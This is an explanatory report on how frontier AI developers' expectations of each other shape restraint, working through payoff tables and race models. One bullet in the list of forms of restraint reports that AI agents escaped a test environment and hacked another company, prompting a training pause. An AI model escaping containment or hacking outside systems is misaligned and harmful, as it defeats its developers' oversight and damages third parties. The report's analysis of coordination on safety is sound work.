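# What Competing AI Developers Expect of Each Other, and When They Hold Back

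## Why one developer's restraint depends on what it expects of the others

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and each decides how fast to train and release new ones partly by guessing what the others will do. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also spoke there about a slowdown and said, "I would prefer that." The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and infer that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

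The remarks came from separate conversations, though, and they differ in meaning. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a newsletter report from that week, the question to Hassabis covered every country as well as every company. In a joint session, Amodei agreed with Hassabis's wish for a slightly slower pace, which is less than a pause that stops a defined activity for a time.

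In the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript of the joint session, Amodei spoke of how hard it is to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down", and by "they" he meant geopolitical adversaries building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. So he expected Hassabis to reciprocate but doubted that the adversaries would. Both men were describing conditional restraint, which, unlike unilateral restraint, a firm keeps only if its rivals do likewise.

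### The developers and the forms of restraint

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 the frontier developers are Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and probably Elon Musk's xAI, with Chinese companies some way behind. The leaders are close in capability. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 59, according to Souissi (2026), *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, which uses data to 10 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 46. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

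The order of developers depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by users' blind votes, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic held all top ten places in Arena's overall list for 16–22 November. The best Chinese model came 22nd. OpenAI had no model in that top ten, but its GPT-6.2 Astra came fifth in Arena's front-end coding list. The case for xAI is weaker and rests on the companies it is grouped with. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists it among the signatories of a September 2026 accord on AI safety, but in December CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) named SpaceX, another Musk company, in its place.

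Restraint means giving up speed or revenue for safety. It takes several forms:

- A pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had to pause its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported.
- Pacing, as when a company spreads over six months a training run that it could finish in three.
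- A delayed release, as when a company finishes a model and then keeps it back for two months while engineers repair a fault.
- A limited release. OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS.
- Stronger safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that it has verified.
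- Longer testing, as when a company gives its testers eight weeks with a model instead of two.
- Outside checking. Companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA reported.

All of these have drawbacks for the developer. Safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, and Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2's do so about 55% less often than its predecessor's, which suggests that customers mind. Delaying a release lets competitors get ahead. According to TecAdmin's dates, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, so a company that had held back a finished model that month would have seen its main rivals release theirs.

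### Two games

Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or press on without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a firm cares about, including profit and the risk of a disaster. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does:

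| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A presses on | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by pressing on and 4 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 2 by pressing on and nothing by holding back. The same is true for B with the roles reversed, so both press on and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

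If the reward for pressing on while the rival holds back falls from 5 to 3, and nothing else changes, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The reward might fall because a firm that races alone still risks an accident that ruins it too, or because customers and regulators would punish it.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
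| A presses on | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B's. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both press on. Which one the firms reach depends on what A expects of B, not on the payoffs alone.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p. If A presses on, its expected payoff is 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or p + 2. A does better by holding back when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p is above two thirds. With the same technology and the same profits at stake, two firms will therefore both race if each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, but both will hold back if each thinks the chance is 70%.

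In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is still worth 4p to A, but pressing on is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Pressing on is therefore better by 2 − p. This advantage shrinks from 2 points to 1 as A grows more confident that B will hold back, so A is better off pressing on even if it is certain of B's restraint. A firm in this position needs different payoffs to have a reason to hold back, because reassurance about its rival won't change which choice is better.

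It therefore matters a good deal which table describes the developers, and people use the label "prisoner's dilemma" loosely. Transformer and Axios both apply it to companies that would be better off slowing down together but dare not slow down alone, which is true in both tables. Hassabis's answer at Davos doesn't settle which table applies either. Mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual racing 2 in both games, so a chief executive in either could sincerely favour a pause that everyone joined. The games differ in whether he would keep to the pause once his rivals had stopped and he could pull ahead by carrying on. That may also change with the level of risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm presses on whatever its rival does while the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from scaling. When that risk is high, the firm stops if and only if its rival stops.

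### What makes cooperation easier

The payoffs come from markets, law and technology, and some of them can change. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from this idea in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. Companies in most industries have outside reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers often can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators lack the detailed knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country.

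Competition then makes matters worse. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, winning is barely worth it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The paper argues that this is most plausibly because law and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failures.

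Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Under an older definition of that term, each party does better by defecting regardless of what others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues replace that condition with "given what we expect others will do", so their definition also covers the assurance game. Companies can cooperate in their sense by all keeping to some acceptable level of safety work, while still competing as hard as they like on research.

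They identify five conditions that make such cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning the probability p itself. The other four are payoffs, and they determine how much trust a firm needs. Write *a* for what a firm gets when both hold back, *b* when it holds back alone, *c* when it presses on alone and *d* when both press on. In an assurance game, holding back pays when

p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

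The required probability falls when the shared gains from restraint are larger (*a*), when a firm loses less if its rival defects (*b*), when it gains less by defecting itself (*c*), and when a race would hurt both firms more (*d*). In the assurance table above, raising *a* or *b* by one point, or lowering *c* or *d* by one point, lowers the required probability from two thirds to one half. Liability for harm, for instance, lowers *c* and *d*, while customers who will pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*.

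The prisoner's dilemma is harder to change. Only a larger shared gain or a smaller gain from defecting can turn it into an assurance game, because those two payoffs determine a firm's best response to a rival that holds back. Reducing the loss to the firm that gets left behind is not enough. Askell and colleagues argue that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. They add that repetition can bring a prisoner's dilemma closer to a stag hunt, since a firm that defects today can expect retaliation tomorrow.

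AI developers surely release models often enough that a company that skimps on testing in one round will soon face its rivals in another. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, and a firm that expects the next training run to decide everything has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards.

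According to the paper, cooperation is also harder when the front-runners are nearly level, because each has more to gain from a small betrayal and so trusts the other less. A one-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is about as close as rivals get. But the paper concedes that being first may be worth less than people assume, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The top place on that index changed hands within the month, and if a lead lasts only weeks, a company gives up less by letting a rival take it. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between selling a chatbot and automating AI research, where a short lead might grow.

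Trust and payoffs also reinforce each other. A company that shows it has good reason to hold back gives its rivals grounds to trust it, and their trust makes its own restraint safer. Distrust can build in the same way, so the paper describes some forgiveness as valuable, because a company that retaliates at the first ambiguous sign may start a spiral over a misunderstanding. Outside backing seems to help. American nuclear operators run a joint inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can punish offenders.

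The paper reasons from game theory and from other industries, and it acknowledges its simplifications. Real companies invest in safety by degrees, and they may neglect it unintentionally or disagree about whether a rival has broken an agreement. Leaving out such disagreements is the most serious simplification for the threshold above, because p is only as reliable as the information behind it.

### Three grounds for expecting restraint

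A firm might have different reasons for thinking a rival will probably hold back. It may believe that rivals follow a shared norm, holding back because their peers, their staff and the public expect them to. It may see only rivalry, and expect others to hold back when they can do so without losing their position, for example because they are far ahead. Or it may expect rivals to cooperate, each holding back because it can verify that the others do.

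These grounds are hard to tell apart while everyone is holding back, because each can lead to the same behavior. In November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic limited a security model to vetted customers. Perhaps the industry now regards open sale of such models as reckless. Perhaps neither company loses much, since the vetted customers still pay and the main competitor doesn't offer wider access. Or each may be watching the other and would sell more widely if the other did.

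Two kinds of event would distinguish them: a rival openly abandons restraint but remains well behind, or a rival catches up while verifiably keeping to the same restraint. The second can happen because companies that exercise restraint on safety can still outdo one another in research.

| Why the firm holds back | A rival drops restraint but stays well behind | A rival draws level and verifiably keeps its restraint |
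|---|---|---|
| Shared norm | Keeps holding back | Keeps holding back |
| Rivalry | Keeps holding back | Presses on |
| Cooperation | Presses on | Keeps holding back |

Real cases will be less clear, because a norm can survive one breach and collapse after five, and a company may hold back for more than one reason. Smaller signs help distinguish norms from rivalry. If a norm is the reason for restraint, a company that breaks it tends to hide the breach or make excuses, and its own employees complain. If rivalry is the reason, restraint should be common in products that no other company is close to matching and rare in products with strong competition.

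Cooperation should leave the clearest evidence, because companies that rely on it have to spend money checking others and letting others check them. An external auditor like the one promised under the White House accord could do this checking, but only if competitors learn what the auditor finds. CNA's report mentions only one compliance review, by an independent committee of each company's own board.

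## Models in which firms choose their safety level once

The payoff tables above give a firm two options, holding back or pressing on, and take its belief about its rival as given. In richer models, a firm chooses its level of safety, and its expectations about its rivals follow from what it knows about them. In the models below, each firm makes this choice only once, at the start.

### The race to the precipice

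*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It was published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, and later papers often refer to it. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

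The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, s. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Between companies, enmity can represent the business the loser forgoes rather than hostility.

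The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to its score. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, that point seldom changes who wins, but if they run from 0 to 0.5, it can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, in which every team correctly predicts how the others choose. Teams therefore don't have to wonder whether a rival will keep its word. The only uncertainty is about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about it.

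Suppose no team knows any capability, its own included. That sounds odd, but the report defends it as close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

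s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if that number is above 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions than weaker ones and still win.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level s, so its AI would work with a probability of less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. It therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, and the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e.

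Suppose there are two firms, with e = 1 and μ = 2. The formulas give complete safety when neither firm knows either capability. When a firm knows only its own capability, its safety level is half that capability. When both firms know both capabilities, the safety level equals the gap between them, up to 1. The table gives the risk of disaster.

| Capabilities of the two firms | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
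|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the top row, the stronger firm chooses a safety level of 0.75 when it knows only its own capability. When both firms know both capabilities, it can't stay at 0.75, because the weaker firm could set its safety level at 0.4 and win by 0.8 to 0.75. The stronger firm has to lower its safety level to 0.3 before the weaker firm gives up.

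On average, this race is more dangerous when firms know their rivals' capabilities. A firm that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak firm wins only if its rivals are weak too. When firms know each other's capabilities, even a strong firm takes risks if the runner-up is close. The ratio between the two average risks grows as capability matters more. With μ = 10, the average risk is about 1% when each firm knows only its own capability and about 10% when each also knows its rival's.

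In this model, the risk is never higher when firms know no one's capability than when they know only their own or both. Which of the other two conditions is riskier can vary with e and μ. When both are 0.5, the average risk is 78% if firms know only their own capability and 67% if they know both. Lower enmity always helps. In the worked example, halving it cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when firms know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know both. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. Having five firms instead of two would raise it from zero to 60% even if firms knew no one's capability. However, more competitors can lower the risk when firms know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is less likely to be a firm with low capability.

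Today's frontier developers resemble the model's dangerous case, because they are nearly level and can see one another's published scores. But those scores leave out what unreleased AI systems can do, and the model's race ends with one winner, while the real lead can change hands within weeks. The model also covers only what firms know about a rival's capability. It doesn't address whether firms should know that a rival has slowed down, which is a separate kind of transparency that conditional restraint requires.

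### When disclosure lowers the risk

The firms with capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, in the middle row of the table, are an exception. They are so far apart that, once they know it, the leader can choose complete safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines this effect in a model of states racing to field a dangerous military technology. The states trade safety against performance under the same three information conditions, and a disaster affects all of them.

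Their main change is that a lead raises a state's probability of winning, whereas in the precipice model the slightest lead guarantees victory. A race is more "decisive" the more a small lead raises that probability, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that revealing capabilities lowers risk when states discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, but gives states that discover they are close a reason to compete harder.

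Decisiveness should affect how much harm disclosing a narrow gap does. Suppose, in an invented variant of the earlier example, that a firm needs a lead of half a point to be sure of winning, and that its chances rise evenly from 50% at a tie. Two firms that know they are equally capable would then each choose a safety level of 0.5, instead of zero under the original rule. For the firms with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the risk with full knowledge falls from 70% to 48%. Ordinary sales of AI models are probably not very decisive, since several companies sell at once, but a race to automate AI research might be.

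Information can also make agreements easier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the precipice model to firms and adds a pledge to share the winnings. Receiving a share makes losing less bad for a firm, so the pledge works much like a reduction in enmity. According to the paper, more information often increases the incentive to join, and firms that signed before knowing their position in the race would not want to back out after learning it. The same disclosure might intensify a race between two evenly matched firms and also make them more willing to sign an agreement that eases it.

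### More firms, and one firm's example

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) look more closely at the number of competitors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

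They also find that the expected payoff to firms from reaching AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but that firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The effect of money on safety changes at the same point. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can pay for both speed and safety, but when there are many, it increases the danger.

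Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models when firms deploy and finds that making the catastrophe worse deters nobody, because a loss that falls equally on winner and loser cancels out when a firm compares deploying with waiting. This result depends on treating the rival's deployment as inevitable. In the precipice model, by contrast, the prospect of disaster does restrain a firm, because its own precautions reduce the risk if it wins. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow firms down, because they may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

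UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm can sometimes improve matters by going first. If it convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and that response may leave all the firms better off. This works only if competitors believe the commitment before they make their own choices.

Gan (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each fix the share of their computing power that goes to capability research. Moving faster improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy what all three stand to gain. Each lab considers only its own loss from the risk it adds. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human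 scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule on research shares that applied to all three labs would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to them, so neither figure is a finding. The model adds the comparison. When one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and their response depends on how the prize is structured. Requiring all three labs to put 25% of their computing power into safety research, instead of 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

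Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result because the two models concern different disclosures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab learns its rival's score and therefore what it has to beat. Labs in Gan's model receive their rivals' methods, which let them catch up. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete. It would also reach foreign competitors.

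### Which strategy spreads

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors ask instead which kind of conduct takes over if developers copy whatever earns more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, including Han, 2020) sets out the basic race. Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round a developer is either SAFE or UNSAFE. Being SAFE reduces a developer's payoff by k, while being UNSAFE avoids that loss and makes the developer v times as fast.

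In each round, the two developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. With probability q, customers find out that an UNSAFE developer has ignored precautions, and that developer sells nothing in that round. The table gives one developer's payoff per round, with figures for k = 1, b = 4 and v = 1.5.

| Developer, rival | Payoff per round | If q = 0 | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
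| SAFE, SAFE | b/2 − k | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAFE, UNSAFE | (1 − q)b/(v + 1) + qb − k | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE, SAFE | (1 − q)vb/(v + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE, UNSAFE | (1 − q²)b/2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

When exposure is impossible, a developer does better to be UNSAFE whether its rival is SAFE or UNSAFE. At q = 0.5, it still does better to be UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, but against an UNSAFE rival it does better to be SAFE and gain the customers that rival loses.

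The developer that finishes first also wins a prize of 10,000, or half of it in a tie. But an UNSAFE developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. A SAFE rival keeps its own gains, unlike in the models above, where catastrophes are shared. Although there are many rounds, each developer in this version makes only one choice, to be always SAFE or always UNSAFE.

A strategy tends to spread if it earns more than the alternative against a rival that is equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE. This is the trust threshold from the assurance game with p set at one half. In a race of 100 rounds, developers would all earn more by being SAFE once the probability of disaster from UNSAFE conduct exceeds 33%, but SAFE conduct spreads only when that probability is above about 78%. Between these two values, UNSAFE conduct spreads as developers copy one another, and they all earn less than if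 they had all been SAFE.

Exposure does little to encourage safety in so short a race. Raising q from zero to 0.5 lowers the 78% threshold by less than one percentage point, because a developer that customers catch loses one round's sales but can still win the prize. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is remote and sales matter most. SAFE conduct then spreads only if the probability of disaster is above 64% when q is zero, or above about 40% when q is 0.25. When q is 0.5, it spreads even with no risk of disaster. So the threat of losing customers should restrain a company that depends on current revenue much more than one that expects the next model to decide the race. A penalty that took the prize away from an exposed developer would matter in both kinds of race.

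Cimpeanu and colleagues mainly study networks of competing developers. They find that UNSAFE conduct becomes much less common when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with few. But they simulate populations of 100 to 1,024 developers, so we can probably infer little from this about a frontier with five companies.

Their payoffs can also be used to work out what a voluntary commitment has to achieve. Suppose we add to their game a pledge to be SAFE, which developers can choose to sign. Sincere signatories are SAFE towards other signatories and UNSAFE towards anyone who refuses to sign. The race still lasts 100 rounds, with q at 0.5 and a 50% probability of disaster from UNSAFE conduct. At these values, SAFE conduct would die out without the pledge.

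Two sincere signatories now earn 51 each per round. A developer that refuses to sign earns about 38 against any rival, and a sincere signatory also earns 38 against a refuser. A developer therefore does better by signing if its rival signs and no worse if its rival refuses, so sincere signatories displace open racers.

Without a penalty, developers that sign the pledge and then cheat would take over. A cheat earns about 76 against a sincere signatory, which earns less than 2. For sincere signing to spread at the cheats' expense, the penalty on a cheat has to average about 30.5 per round. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty for each detected breach has to be about 61, which is more than an honest developer earns in a round.

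### What a single choice leaves out

The models lead to different conclusions about information and the value of one firm's example, largely because they rest on different assumptions about winning and who bears the harm.

| Model | What firms know | What follows for safety | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No capabilities, their own, or everyone's | Risk is lowest when firms know nothing; a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions | The slightest lead wins everything |
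| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same three conditions | Disclosure reduces competition if it reveals a wide gap | A lead changes the odds of winning |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The number of rivals and their resources | More firms mean more speed and more danger | Speed and safety use the same scarce resources |
| Gan | How the race works and what rivals stand to gain | One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule | A lab bears only part of the hazard it adds and gains by arriving first |
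| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Which strategy earns more | Exposure promotes safety in long races and barely affects short ones | An exposed developer loses sales but can still win the prize |

In all of these models, a firm chooses its conduct before it sees what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. But teams that can see cuts could also see a rival restore its precautions and respond to that, and the model includes only the end point. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contrasts such one-time decisions with a game in which firms adjust their speed as they watch each other. When people played a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE race in a laboratory, they took account of their opponent's previous move and of who was ahead (*Falling Behind Drives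 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). A firm that chooses once can neither punish a rival for speeding up nor reward it for slowing down, so these models may make restraint look harder to sustain than it is among companies that release new AI models every few weeks.

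## Models in which firms watch each other and can stop

Two models, both by Fudenberg and Koh, let firms react to each other as they go. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), each firm can stop at any time but can never restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), firms can also slow down, pause and resume.

### Why both firms stop when each can see the other

In the first model, two equal firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. Using the technology carries no risk, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

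If a firm carries on for another moment after its rival has stopped, its profit becomes slightly higher for good, but it might lose everything. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the rate at which disasters arrive.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms that are level can each raise their profit by 0.8 per unit of time, 0.3 from having a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking the rival's market share. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, reaching 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. From then on, a firm that sees its rival stop wants to stop too.

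Now suppose both firms are still going at 3.5. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop immediately, which ends the risk. If it continues, the extra profit isn't worth the danger even in the best case, where its rival makes no further progress. So both firms stop by 3.5 in every equilibrium.

This removes the bad outcome from the assurance game. A firm doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works for more than two firms. Each time a firm stops, one fewer is left in the race, until the last one prefers to stop too.

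The argument requires that firms see a stop at once and that their rationality be common knowledge. It also does not show that the stopping point is safe. In the example, the chance of a disaster before 3.5 is 78%. If the firms always split the market evenly, so that neither could take customers from the other, they would stop at about 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster. Perfect information therefore lets the firms coordinate a stop, but competition for customers still delays it.

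### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. News of a stop arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure its rival is still racing.

The delay is costly for whoever stops first. Its own technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the risk of disaster continues until the rival finds out and stops too. The paper works through an example with these values:

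| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.1 | Rate at which a firm discounts future profit |
| λ | 1 | Rate at which disasters arrive while at least one firm is advancing |
| α | 0.5 | Rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit |
| β | 0.25 | Rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit |

Since λ is larger than α, a firm already wants to stop if it knows that its rival has. Suppose that each firm currently earns 1 per unit of time. There are three basic outcomes:

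- If both race forever, each firm's profit grows at α − β, or 0.25, until disaster strikes. This is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85, or about 1.18.
- If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the first firm's profit shrinks at rate β and the risk continues. This is worth 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35, or about 0.74.
- If both stop together, each earns 1 indefinitely. This is worth 1/r, or 10.

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out. On average, it gets

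0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, when ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15. If news arrives more slowly than that, neither firm gains by stopping while the other races. Both racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain eventually. The firms might still both stop, but their incentives don't guarantee it.

At a news rate of 1/15, news takes an average of 15 units of time to arrive, while a disaster takes an average of one, so the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. That chance is enough here because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

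The formula also implies that firms need faster news to coordinate when progress is more profitable or when they care less about the future. Slower news is enough when the technology is more dangerous or when each firm's progress reduces the other's profit more, because both make an endless race less attractive.

When news arrives at a rate above 1/15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second, so each has a reason to delay. At ω = 0.5, stopping first is worth 3.24. A firm whose rival has already stopped can expect 5.45 if it keeps going until the news reaches it, because it improves its position in the meantime.

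Faster news reduces this advantage, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. The paper's general guarantee is weak, though. With the values above, it applies only when ω is higher than about 18. Even at ω = 100, it guarantees only that the average overshoot is at most 0.18 units of time, which is long enough for a 16% chance of disaster. The actual overshoot could be much shorter.

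### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop after learning that the firm itself had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption too. A rival may now be what they call a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever it sees. Such a rival needn't be irrational, since a company whose leaders thought the danger negligible would behave the same way. Here, a "responsive" rival is one that would stop.

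A firm's trust is the probability p that its rival is responsive. The paper expresses trust as odds, p/(1 − p), so a 20% probability gives odds of 0.25. Suppose ω is 0.5, which means an average lag of two units of time.

Stopping first is a gamble for a firm. If its rival is responsive, the firm gets 3.24 instead of the 1.18 it would get from racing, a gain of 2.07. If its rival never stops, the firm gets 0.74, a loss of 0.44. Stopping first is worthwhile when the odds that the rival is responsive are above 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21.

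Alternatively, both firms may expect to stop at the same moment. If the rival is responsive, a firm that stops on time gets 10, while one that keeps going until it confirms that the rival has stopped gets 5.45. Stopping on time gains 4.55 against a responsive rival and again loses 0.44 against one that never stops, so it is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is responsive are at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.10.

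| Odds of a responsive rival | Probability | What happens if both firms are in fact responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 0.10 to 0.21 | 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 0.21 | Above 17% | The probability that both race forever is at most (0.21/odds)² |

At even odds, the limit in the last row is about 4%. In the first row, two firms race to disaster although each would have stopped if it had seen the other stop. In the middle row, neither firm will stop first, so the outcome depends on whether they share an expectation about when to stop. If both believed they would stop on a certain date, the outcome could change even if their trust and profits did not.

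Greater transparency makes stopping first less risky, because the rival finds out sooner. But it also means a firm needs more trust to stop at the agreed moment. A firm that keeps going learns sooner whether its rival has stopped, so it loses less by waiting for confirmation. As ω rises from 0.5 to 2, the value of waiting rises from 5.45 to 8.08, so the gain from stopping on time shrinks from 4.55 to 1.92.

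The table shows the effect on two responsive firms that each put the odds at 0.09, a probability of about 8%:

| News rate ω | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Result at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.35 | They may stop together or race |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | They race |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | They race |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.086 | One can stop first and the other follow |

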